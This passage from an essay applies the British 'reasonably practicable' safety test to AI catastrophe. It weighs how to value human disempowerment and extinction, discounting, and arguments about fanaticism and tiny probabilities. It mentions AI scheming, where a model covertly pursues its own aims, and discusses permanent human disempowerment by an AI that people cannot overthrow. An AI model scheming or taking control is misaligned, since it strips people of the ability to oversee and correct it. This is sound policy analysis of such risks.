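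The answer was 168% of average income in Brazil, 236% in France and 219% in the United States. For Americans, that was about $13,000 a month, which adds up to $6.3 million over 40 years, or $3.7 million discounted at 3% a year. The usual American value of a statistical life is $10 million, so by this measure living without elections for life is between 37% and 63% as bad as death.

There are good reasons to doubt a figure that high. The imaginary incomes ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so nobody considered an offer to triple their income, and Adserà and colleagues extrapolated from much smaller differences. They also measured the compensation people would demand for giving up elections, which can be far more than people could afford to pay to keep them. A minority in each country gave elections no value or preferred to do without them.

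Elections are also an imperfect substitute for human control. Permanent disempowerment would be worse than dictatorship in one way, because citizens of a dictatorship can hope to outlive or overthrow the dictator. But people who imagine a country without elections may be thinking of secret police and corruption, which a well-run AI government might not have. A survey closer to the VPF would ask what people would pay to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of permanent disempowerment. If they would pay £5 for that and £20 to remove the same chance of death, f would be a quarter.

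### A right without a price

Some philosophers would object to putting any price on control. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) describes an argument by Robert Sparrow, who draws on Philip Pettit's theory that freedom means not having a master. A horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes is still not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any time. Sparrow argues that people would be in the same position under a friendly superintelligent AI. It might consult them and never harm them, but they could not overthrow it if it changed its mind.

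On this view, the AI's unchecked power is itself the wrong, even if the AI never uses it. The disproportion factor then has no priced harm to multiply. A regulator could treat the breach as a matter for judgement, since the legal test is mainly qualitative, or set a maximum acceptable probability and rule out anything above it. Without such a limit, a right that no cost can outweigh would forbid any AI system with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking control.

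The table shows the most a developer would have to spend to cut the chance of disempowerment by one in a million, assuming a disproportion factor of ten and HSE's figure for human cost.

| How the loss is valued | Fraction of extinction | Most the developer must spend |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only, if nobody dies | 0 | Nothing |
| A tenth of extinction | 0.1 | £14 billion |
| Loss of autonomy on ICECAP-A | 0.18 | £25 billion |
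| American valuation of free elections | 0.37 to 0.63 | £51 billion to £88 billion |
| As bad as extinction | 1 | £139 billion |
| A right without a price | None | No figure; depends on the limit set |

Apart from the first and last rows, the results differ by a factor of ten, but a developer would have to accept a £1 billion safeguard under any of them. The important decision is whether to give lost control any substantial value.

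### Could life under AI be good?

Luck doubts that domination by a friendly AI would be so bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to God, whom nobody could overthrow either, so anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Kulveit and colleagues are much more worried, but they accept that a government run by AI might bring less crime, less corruption and better public services.

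The comparison with God works only if the ruler is certain to be good. A perfectly good God is good by definition, but a developer would have to show that its AI was friendly and would remain so. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI would run the world as well as people would, and thinks life would be worthless if it didn't. The expected loss is still a tenth of the loss from extinction, which is enough to justify the £14 billion in the table.

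Someone more optimistic might think that the good outcome would make life 20% better than it would be under human control. The expected gain is then 18% and the expected loss 10%, so a safeguard that kept humans in charge would do more harm than good. That conclusion holds only if people couldn't get most of the same benefits without giving up control.

Bostrom offers a reason for keeping control even when the alternative looks attractive. People don't yet know what the best future would be, so they benefit from staying able to recognise mistakes and change direction. An AI government could be excellent for a century and then turn out to have an unforeseen flaw, and by then its subjects would have no way to correct it.

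*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If so, people might lose very little by handing over much of their work and many of their decisions to AI. A developer who relied on this to refuse a safeguard would need to show that people could still take those decisions back.

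## Why do some argue that no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to extinction?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. They point out that if releasing an advanced AI system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe or total disempowerment, the severity would "appear to be infinite". This is a problem because risk is usually assessed by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. They think ALARP eases the problem, because a developer could still release the system once any further reduction in risk would cost grossly more than it achieved.

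Under ALARP, assessors consider what more a developer could do, so a developer that has run out of useful measures has met the duty even if some risk remains. If assessors judged the total risk alone, an infinite severity would rule out every system, however careful its developer had been.

The help ends as soon as somebody thinks of another measure. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, which reportedly cut the risk of scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer might accept what remains as residual risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining risk were a 1% chance of extinction and that a further technique would lower it to 0.9%. The benefit is a thousandth of an infinite loss, which is still infinite, so the developer must adopt the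 technique at any price. The earlier improvement also makes no difference to the calculation, since 10% of an infinite loss is no larger than 1% of it.

An infinite loss therefore stays infinite in the ALARP formula. ALARP solves the problem only if someone first gives the loss a finite value, or if inspectors rely on judgement instead of multiplying. Feakins and colleagues write "appear", which leaves room for either.

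### The premises

Written out in full, the argument that no finite cost is too high runs as follows:

1. A duty-holder may refuse a safeguard only if C > DF × Δp × L.
2. The safeguard lowers the chance of extinction, so Δp is above zero.
3. The cost, C, is finite.
4. For extinction, either the disproportion factor, DF, or the loss, L, is infinite.
5. The right-hand side is therefore infinite, C can never exceed it, and the duty-holder can never refuse.

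The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is the British test in numerical form. The second is easy to satisfy, because almost any precaution has some effect, even if nobody could measure it. The third holds when a safeguard costs only money, time and trouble, but fails if the safeguard could itself lead to extinction. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise.

### A factor with no maximum

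British regulators raise the disproportion factor with the risk, and no court has set a maximum. This doesn't make the factor infinite for extinction, as someone might conclude, because a factor can rise without limit and still be finite for every risk. For example, if the factor were one plus one for every million deaths, it would have no maximum, but it would be 8,201 for 8.2 billion deaths. At HSE's human cost of £1,694,000 per death, a safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth about £13,900 before the factor is applied, and the developer could refuse it if it cost more than about £114 million.

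The weakest argument for an infinite right-hand side is that the factor itself becomes infinite at extinction. For that to happen, the factor has to depend on something that falls to zero, such as the number of survivors. A regulator could divide the world's population by the number of people left alive. The factor would be two if half of humanity died and 100 if 99% did, and it would have no finite value if everyone died. But a disaster that left 10,000 survivors would get a factor of 820,000 whether or not they could rebuild, which is hard to justify. Extinction adds the loss of the future, but that loss belongs in L rather than in the factor.

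### Counting everyone who might have lived

The philosophical case usually starts with L. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the local supercluster of galaxies. He calculated that each second of delay in spreading loses the potential for at least a hundred trillion lives. Extinction would lose all the potential lives, so on a utilitarian view safety matters far more than speed, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

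His 2013 paper gives a more cautious estimate. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, it could hold 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) future lives of normal length. If humanity settles space and minds run on computers, he puts the figure at 10⁵² or more.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate the expected number of future lives at 10²⁴, or 10¹⁴ if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. They suggest that $1 billion of well-directed spending on AI safety could cut existential risk by at least 1 in 100,000. Each $100 spent would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives on their main estimate, or 100 lives on the lower one.

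The table applies HSE's human cost to each of these totals. The last column gives the smallest cut in the chance of extinction that would oblige a developer to spend a year of the world's output, about £90 trillion, at a disproportion factor of ten.

| Lives lost | Loss | Smallest cut that justifies a year of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (people now alive) | £13.9 quadrillion | 1 in 1,500 |
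| 10¹⁴ | £1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 19 million |
| 10¹⁶ | £1.7 × 10²² | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| 10²⁴ | £1.7 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10⁵² | £1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 1 in 1.9 × 10⁴⁵ |

Every figure in the table is finite, so premise 4 is still false. If extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk saves 10,000 lives on average, which is worth £17 billion. A developer could refuse to spend most of the world's income on that cut. Bostrom's delay of ten million years is also finite. If the value of a cut is proportional to its size, a one-in-a-trillion cut would be worth a delay of about nine hours.

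For safeguards with a noticeable effect, though, it hardly matters whether the value of preventing extinction is astronomical or infinite. At 10¹⁶ lives, cutting the risk by one in a million is worth about 190 years of world output, even at a disproportion factor of one. Nobody could pay that, so in practice the developer would have to do everything it could afford. A finite value only lets it refuse safeguards that achieve almost nothing, and at 10²⁴ lives or more it could refuse hardly any of those.

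Also, Greaves and MacAskill ask where an extra $100 does the most good, which is a different question from the one a safety inspector asks. Someone can agree that the money does the most good when spent on reducing existential risk without thinking that a company must spend without limit on it.

### Would these people count?

British nuclear regulation gives some support for counting future people. ONR expects duty-holders to protect future generations "as effectively as the present one", because nuclear projects can last long enough to affect several generations. It also typically rejects attempts to delay dismantling an old site if the only reason is that discounting makes later costs look smaller.

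The family in 2150 will exist whatever the operator does, but after an extinction there would be no such family to protect. ONR's expectation rules out treating people as less important because they live later, but it does not show that it is a harm if later generations never exist. Bostrom's estimates assume that it is, and that preventing a good life from ever starting is about as bad as ending one. Many philosophers reject this because they think never existing harms nobody.

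A compromise between the two views still leaves a very large loss. If a regulator gives each potential life 1% of the weight of an existing one, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives become 10¹⁴, which is still about 12,000 times the present population. To keep L near the present-generation figure, a regulator has to give future lives almost no weight, or find another reason to count them for less.

### Discounting the future

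The usual reason in government is discounting. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) built a standard rate of 3.5% a year from three parts: 0.5% for impatience, the preference for having benefits sooner; 1% for catastrophic risk, meaning unpredictable events that appraisals normally leave out; and 2% for expected growth in consumption, because an extra pound is worth less to someone richer. The 2% doesn't apply to health and life, because a year of life is worth no less to someone richer, so the rate for those was 1.5%.

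Even a small constant rate makes an endless future finite. If y is the value of one year of life for the whole population and r is the discount rate, then

y/(1 + r) + y/(1 + r)² + y/(1 + r)³ + … = y / r

At a discount rate of 1.5%, humanity's entire future is worth about 67 times as much as one year. People now alive might have 40 years left on average, which are worth about 30 after discounting. Counting all future generations would therefore make the loss from extinction only about 2.2 times as large, or roughly £31 quadrillion. HM Treasury lowered the rate to about 1.1% for years 76 to 125. If that rate continued for ever, the future would be worth about 79 years instead of 67.

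Space settlement would change this less than Bostrom's numbers suggest. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation that spreads in every direction can grow at most with the cube of time. A constant discount rate eventually reduces each year's value faster than this growth increases it, so the total stays finite.

The reply depends heavily on a discount rate that may not be appropriate for extinction. The Stern Review of climate economics concluded in 2006 that impatience was not ethically defensible where a decision irreversibly transfers wealth from the future to the present. HM Treasury partly accepted this by requiring an extra calculation without impatience for any proposal lasting more than 50 years. Extinction is as irreversible as a harm can be. Without impatience, the discount rate for life falls to 1%, and the whole future counts for as much as 100 undiscounted years.

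That last 1% is entirely an allowance for catastrophic risk, which is an odd reason to care less about preventing a catastrophe. If the 1% were the yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. But HM Treasury meant it to cover events unconnected with the proposal, plus a premium because benefits tend to rise and fall with incomes. It did not intend the figure as an estimate of extinction risk. If the true background risk were 1 in 100,000 a year, the same calculation, with no discount for impatience, would make the future worth 100,000 years.

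### A new official rate

The government has since changed its approach. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for HM Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a standard rate of 3% that would also apply to health, once analysts had converted it into money. They would drop the separate calculation that leaves out impatience. Projects that affect several generations would instead report their undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people can discuss fairness openly. They recommend no discount rate beyond 125 years, where analysts would have to set out the effect on welfare explicitly.

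In November the University of York (2026) reported that the government had cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% and accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The change took effect in an October update to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which departments must follow when they propose significant public spending and should use when they appraise regulations.

Freeman and Groom recommend allowing a discount rate of 1.5% for projects that insure society against severe systemic risks, because such projects are most valuable when everything else is going badly. Their examples are preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. Safeguards against an AI catastrophe seem to qualify too. A benefit 100 years away would then keep 34% of its value, compared with 8% at their standard rates.

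They also suggest that growth of about 2% a year in the monetary value of health could be an acceptable default. Combined with the lower discount rate of 1.5%, this makes later lives count for more than earlier ones. Their rate for insurance projects falls further over time, so a life saved 125 years from now would count for about 3.3 times as much as one saved today. If the sum continued for ever, it would have no limit, and a discounting method designed for ordinary public projects would produce an infinite L. Ending the table at 125 years prevents this, but then the official method provides no way to value most of the future that extinction would destroy.

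### If the danger never passes

Someone who refuses to discount future people at all still has to allow for the chance that they never exist. The philosopher David Thorstad does this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future, counting each century that humanity survives, is

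v × (1 − r) / r

A measure that removes a fraction f of this century's risk, but leaves later centuries as dangerous as before, adds only f × v, where v is the value of one century. Even removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth no more than one century.

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, cutting it to 19% in this one removes a twentieth of this century's risk, which is worth a twentieth of a century, or five years of human life. That benefit is large but far from astronomical. Oddly, the more dangerous someone thinks the world will remain, the less a one-point cut in this century's risk is worth.

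Reducing the risk is worth much more if the present danger is temporary. If the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 a century after this century, the same cut of one percentage point is worth about 100 centuries, 2,000 times as much. Anyone who relies on estimates of 10¹⁶ lives or more needs good enough reason to expect such a fall, and Thorstad doubts that there is one.

For AI, one possible reason is that safe, advanced systems might help to control other dangers. If so, the long future depends on somebody eventually building those systems, and a safeguard that prevented this forever would lose much of the value the argument gives it. Thorstad's limit also applies less to a safeguard that works permanently, such as a lasting method for checking whether a system is safe, because that safeguard lowers the risk in later centuries too.

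### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to guarantee a little extra consumption in a future that might go very badly. According to his "dismal theorem", there is no limit under certain conditions, and this result doesn't depend on counting future lives.

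The reasoning starts with the value of an extra pound, which rises as people become poorer. HM Treasury's February guidance assumed an elasticity of one, which means that the value doubles whenever consumption halves. If there is some chance that consumption falls to half of today's level, some chance that it falls to a quarter, and so on without end, the expected value of an extra pound is its value in each case multiplied by the chance of that case, added up over all the cases.

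| Consumption left | Value of an extra pound | Chance, if it halves each time | Contribution | Chance, if it falls fourfold each time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/16 | 0.75 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 3/64 | 0.375 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 1/16 | 1 | 3/256 | 0.1875 |
| All cases | | 1 | No limit | 1 | 3 |

When the chance halves at each step, every case contributes one, and adding one for ever gives an infinite total. When the chance falls to a quarter at each step, the contributions shrink and add up to three. The first distribution has a fatter tail, meaning that the chance of a disaster falls more slowly as its severity increases.

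Weitzman's contribution was to show why the tail might be fat. If g is the growth of consumption on a logarithmic scale, and η is the elasticity, the expected value of an extra pound is the average of e^(−ηg). When g follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², that average is finite:

e^(−ηm + η²σ²/2)

But nobody knows σ, which measures how variable the future is. People have to estimate it from limited experience, and on Weitzman's assumptions they can never rule out very large values. The expression above grows exponentially with σ², while the probability of a large σ² falls much more slowly. Averaging over every possible σ therefore gives infinity for any degree of risk aversion η above zero.

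This seems to suit advanced AI, with which we have even less experience than with a rapidly warming climate. But in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), the Yale economist William Nordhaus argued that the total is infinite only if two assumptions both hold. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra pound has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus agreed that analysts should take fat tails seriously, but thought these conditions were too special for the theorem to be a general guide.

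The second assumption is more doubtful. Estimates of the elasticity come from people with ordinary incomes, and Freeman and Groom think it is likely between 1 and 1.5 for Britain. Nobody has measured it for a world with a millionth of today's consumption, where everyone would already have starved. Consumption can't fall below zero, so the series of worsening cases ends at extinction. If extinction has a finite value, the sum is finite too. The theorem therefore can't show that extinction is infinitely bad, because its infinite result depends on assuming that the value of avoiding the last step has no limit.

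Weitzman knew this. He set a lower limit on consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life for all of civilisation, and showed that the answer depended heavily on where he set that limit. He concluded only that cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes is much less precise than it looks, not that people should spend everything they have.

To address the same worry, Freeman and Groom recommend subtracting half a percentage point from the discount rate, because unlikely but severe economic shocks make it worth saving more. That adjustment may be too small for extinction, but it shows that economists can take rare disasters seriously without using infinite values.

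### Survival before everything else

The American writer Jonathan Schell reached this conclusion by a moral argument. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war, he wrote that although the risk of extinction may be only fractional, "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", and that nobody has the right to take the gamble. The philosopher Hans Jonas had argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people may risk many things in pursuit of progress, but never the existence of humanity as a whole.

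Schell's infinity is best understood as a ranking that gives survival absolute priority over every other good. A society that follows it chooses the option with the lowest chance of extinction and considers cost, or any other good, only to break a tie. No value of L produces exactly this rule. If L is finite, a large enough cost can outweigh a small enough risk, while if L is infinite, a 10% chance of extinction counts as no worse than a 1% chance. Absolute priority avoids both results, which makes it the most coherent version of the claim that no cost is too high.

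The rule is also very demanding. Nobody treats their own survival this way, since people accept a small risk of death even when they cross a road to buy bread. A government that followed the rule could not spend a pound on schools or cancer treatment if the same pound could lower the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion. Even Bostrom, probably the best-known advocate of putting existential risk first, calls his principle a rule of thumb, because there are clearly other moral ends.

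Defenders can reply that people may gamble with their own lives but not with everyone else's. This is a serious point, since hardly any of the people at risk from an AI system have agreed to it. But it is an objection to imposing the risk, and it offers little guidance on how much anyone must spend to reduce a risk they did not create. It supports a fixed limit on what a developer may do, like those regulators set for intolerable risks, more than a calculation of how much the developer should spend.

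### What an infinite loss does to the test

If premise 4 is true in spite of these replies, the effect on the test is easy to derive. Rearranging the formula, a developer may refuse a safeguard only if

L < C / (DF × Δp)

Suppose a safeguard costs £50 billion and cuts the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. At a disproportion factor of ten, the developer can refuse it if the loss from extinction is below £5 × 10²¹. The present-generation loss of £13.9 quadrillion is far below that threshold, but the loss of 10¹⁶ lives is above it. A more expensive or less effective safeguard has a higher threshold, but still a finite one. If extinction is an infinite loss, it exceeds every such threshold, so the developer must adopt any safeguard that reduces the risk at all.

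In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". If the loss is infinite, the two terms no longer differ, and the only defence for refusing a measure is that it cannot be done or would not reduce the risk at all.

The test also can't be used to rank safeguards. Suppose a developer has £1 billion to spend and two proposals that each cost that much. Secure storage for its models would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 100, and a second backup generator would cut it by one in a trillion. Both have an infinite benefit, so they come out equally good under the formula. A sensible developer would buy the secure storage, but to reach that decision it would have to ignore L and compare the cut in risk per pound.

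That repair works because L cancels out when both safeguards prevent the same loss, so the secure storage is ten billion times better value for any finite L. A developer can use the repair to choose which safeguard to adopt first, but the purpose of the gross disproportion test is to decide when to stop adding safeguards, and the repair doesn't help with that. Regulators also ignore whether a duty-holder can afford a measure, so the list of compulsory safeguards could grow until the company had no money left.

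### When the duty becomes a ban

A developer with a duty to take every possible precaution could still release its system with whatever risk remained. The duty becomes a ban only if not building the system counts as a precaution. Not building it would remove all of the system's remaining risk at a finite cost, mostly lost profit. If extinction is treated as an infinite loss, the developer would then have to abstain however small the risk was.

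British practice is ambiguous about this. ONR prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and Feakins and colleagues call elimination the first line of defence. But ONR's example is replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that does not burn, which leaves the machine running. ONR also lets operators count profit lost while a power station is shut as part of the sacrifice, so a temporary shutdown can clearly be a safeguard. It deals with permanent closure mainly through its limits on risk. If it judges a risk intolerable, it expects the operator to stop unless there is no safer alternative.

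Abstaining is harder to distinguish from a safeguard once delay counts as one. Suppose a developer has finished its tests, and another week would find one more fault and slightly lower the risk. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the developer must wait. The same reasoning applies the following week, so the developer can never release the system as long as each week of testing lowers the risk. A regulator who accepted delay as a safeguard, but not abstaining, would therefore require much the same thing as abstention.

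Treating extinction as a finite loss can also lead to a ban. If not building a system counts as a safeguard, it might cost the developer £500 billion in lost profit. Counting only the loss of the present generation, and using a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would still have to abstain whenever the remaining chance of extinction was above about 1 in 280,000. Many AI researchers think the risk is far higher than that. Treating the loss as infinite extends the ban to systems with a one-in-a-trillion risk, which almost nobody would otherwise want to ban.

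Even then, the ban follows only if abstaining carries no risk of extinction. If the developer abstains, a competitor might build a more dangerous system, or humanity might lack a technology that could have prevented another catastrophe. If either could lead to extinction, the expected loss is infinite whether or not the developer builds, so comparing expected losses cannot settle the choice. A rule that gives survival absolute priority can still settle it, because the developer must then choose whichever option makes extinction less likely, but that option may be to build. A developer convinced that a careless rival would otherwise build the system first could claim that the rule required it to go ahead.

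## Does an unbounded factor lead to fanaticism and paralysis?

If no cost is too high to prevent extinction, anyone who can describe a possible route to it can force a developer to spend without limit. A campaigner might tell an AI regulator that a common method of training models has a one in a trillion chance of ending in human extinction, and that replacing the method would cost £50 billion. The campaigner has no evidence, only a chain of events that nobody can prove impossible. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the regulator must still order the replacement, and must do the same for every similar claim that follows.

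Decision theorists call this fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous gain, or of avoiding an enormous loss, to any certain modest good. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates it with a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward the next day. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day. The mugger says he has magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, which makes the offer worth 100 days on average, so he hands over the wallet.

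The mugger's offer is always finite, but he can keep raising it. Treating extinction as a large finite loss instead of an infinite one therefore protects the regulator only if something limits the size of that loss. If only people now alive count, and each death is valued at HSE's human cost, closing the campaigner's route is worth £13,900. At a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would have to spend at most £139,000. But the campaigner can reply that extinction would also prevent 10²⁴ future lives. The benefit then rises to about 19,000 years of world output, and the developer has to pay the £50 billion.

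Pascal has a better defence earlier in the dialogue, when he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than one of 100. If his belief had kept falling at least as fast as the offers rose, no offer would have been worth accepting. A regulator can similarly doubt that the future will be as large as the campaigner says. But to cancel the difference between 10²⁴ lives and Bostrom's highest estimate of 10⁵², the regulator would have to think the larger future 10²⁸ times less likely, and it is hard to see what could justify such confidence.

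*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub and replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic guesses about how everyday actions might affect it. This is closer to the regulator's problem, because the campaigner doesn't need to claim anything supernatural.

### A sequence that forces a choice

The regulator could refuse to listen, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this also has a drawback. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything, and dies that night.

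They point out that the same problem arises with losses. In the table below, each risk is 1% less likely than the one before but would kill ten times as many people.

| Risk | Chance | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 1,000 |
| 1 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 98.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 | 97.03% | 1 million |
| 10 | 90.4% | 10¹³ |
| 2,750 | About 1 in a trillion | 10²⁷⁵³ |

Each risk seems worse than the one before it. But if that is always true, the last risk is worse than the first, and a regulator should let 1,000 people die for certain to remove a one in a trillion chance of something larger. There are three ways to respond:

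- **Recklessness:** the regulator accepts the conclusion. This is what most other philosophers call fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** the regulator says that at some point the next risk is no worse, however many lives it would cost, because it is slightly less likely.
- **Breaking transitivity:** the regulator agrees that each risk is worse than the one before, but denies that the last is worse than the first.

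An unbounded loss makes a regulator reckless, whereas counting only people now alive makes a regulator timid, because the loss stops growing once they are all dead. That happens at risk 7, which would kill 10 billion people. The timid regulator would judge each later risk to be slightly better than the one before it.

Recklessness about finite losses also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call "infinity obsession", where any chance of an infinite loss, however small, is enough to justify a sacrifice. If it is worth letting 1,000 people die to avoid a one in a trillion chance of some vast finite loss, it must be at least as worthwhile to avoid the same chance of an infinite one. A regulator who is reckless only about finite losses still cares how likely a loss is, because a less likely loss has to be larger to justify the same sacrifice.

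### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers accept fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) compares spending $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly save one life, with spending it on research that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the bednets are better, but distrusts it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

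His main argument is that people who reject fanaticism must let irrelevant facts affect their choices. A simplified version, adapted from Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism*, starts with a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 10% chance of saving 11. A distant planet that nobody here can affect has a 10% chance of containing no happy lives and a 9% chance of containing each number from one to ten. It contains none in exactly the cases where the gamble here would succeed. The table shows the chance of each total across both places.

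| Choice here | Total of 1 | Each total from 2 to 10 | Total of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one for certain | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Take the gamble | 9% | 9% | 10% |

With the planet included, the gamble is clearly better, because it moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best. Someone who would refuse the gamble without the planet but has to accept it with the planet is choosing what to do on Earth based on a place they cannot affect. The same reasoning applies to a one in a trillion chance of saving slightly more than a trillion lives. In Wilkinson's version, the choice depends on how uncertain people are about life in ancient Egypt, which he thinks is more absurd than fanaticism.

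Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds a problem with the principle that people should ignore whatever they cannot affect, which this argument relies on. He describes a lottery in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The lottery produces two happy lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, four if it comes on the second, eight on the third, and so on. A worse lottery has the same chances but always produces one fewer life. If the principle is true, two copies of the better lottery, one here and one far away, must be better than two copies of the worse one.

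But an extra coin can link the two worse lotteries so that whenever one produces a single life, the other produces one less than double the better lottery's result. For example, if the first head comes on the second toss, the two better lotteries produce 4 lives each and the two worse ones produce 1 and 7, so both pairs total 8. The totals are equal wherever the first head comes, so the pair of better lotteries is no better than the pair of worse ones.

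Limiting the principle to lotteries with a finite number of outcomes removes the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Kosonen doubts that this is enough, because any reason for ignoring distant planets in finite cases seems to apply in infinite ones too. A fanatic can also end up paying unnecessarily. In some lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes, every outcome has a finite value, so a fanatic who learned the result would pay, say, $100 to exchange it for a ticket in a similar lottery. Knowing this in advance, the fanatic would pay $50 to rule out the exchange, even though declining it later would be free.

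Russell says he does not know whether fanaticism is true and finds all the consistent views "very strange". A regulator therefore cannot claim that logic requires an unbounded loss or rules one out. The case against the campaigner's demand needs a more practical basis.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. It is hard to decide what counts as very small, and Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignored it. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people may reasonably differ.

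Monton's threshold would let Pascal keep his wallet, since he put the chance that the mugger would keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. It would not let the regulator dismiss the campaigner, because a one in a trillion chance is 2,000 times larger than the threshold. Buffon's threshold would, but it would also exclude risks that British safety law covers. The chemical plant in HSE's 2004 checklist had a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year, and the company still had to weigh the cost of removing that risk against the benefit.

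One of Kosonen's other objections to ignoring small probabilities is that the answer depends on how people divide up the risk. If the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years is 1%, the average chance in any one hour is about 1 in 9 million, so someone who applied Buffon's threshold hour by hour would ignore the whole 1%. Nobody sensible would do that, but the rule gives no reason against it.

Another is that a tiny improvement becomes worth nothing. A free safeguard that removed a one in a quintillion chance of extinction would be no better than no safeguard, even though it could only help. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who excludes remote possibilities will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one. The results are even odder near the threshold. If it were one in a million, a regulator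 would do more to prevent a single death with a probability just above that than to prevent extinction with a probability just below it.

More careful versions of the rule avoid some of these problems. Under tail discounting, a decision-maker ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores both ends of the list if they are unlikely enough. This avoids having to decide how finely to divide the outcomes, but Kosonen shows that people who follow it can also end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't solve this.

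Ignoring tiny probabilities is still a sensible habit, because nobody can reliably estimate a one-in-a-trillion chance and regulators have limited time. But a fixed cut-off is hard to defend as a principle, and a developer could exploit it by dividing one large risk into many small ones.

### Putting a limit on the loss

A regulator could instead set a limit on how bad any outcome can be in its calculations. This doesn't change the probabilities, and it works only if the limit is fairly low. If the limit is 10¹⁶ lives, closing the campaigner's one in a trillion route is worth £17 billion, and a disproportion factor of ten still makes the £50 billion replacement compulsory. The developer can refuse the replacement if the limit is the number of people now alive.

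Beckstead and Thomas test such limits with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the prize is changed so that it saves 10,000 lives in 99 out of 100 wins and 999 in the other. That is obviously an improvement. A second change raises the usual prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the rare one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, 99 out of 100 wins save an enormous number of lives, and the other saves nobody. Anyone who sets a limit has to say that one of these changes was not worth making, because a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many lives did not make up for a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.

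They also object that if the limit applies to the total value of the world, the importance of saving lives here depends on how many good lives exist in other galaxies, since those lives could already have brought the total close to the limit. They are particularly doubtful about limits on how bad things can get, because an extra year of misery seems just as bad however many came before it. Kosonen (2022) shows in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that limits, combined with a view that adds up everyone's wellbeing, can favour a choice that is better for nobody and worse for some.

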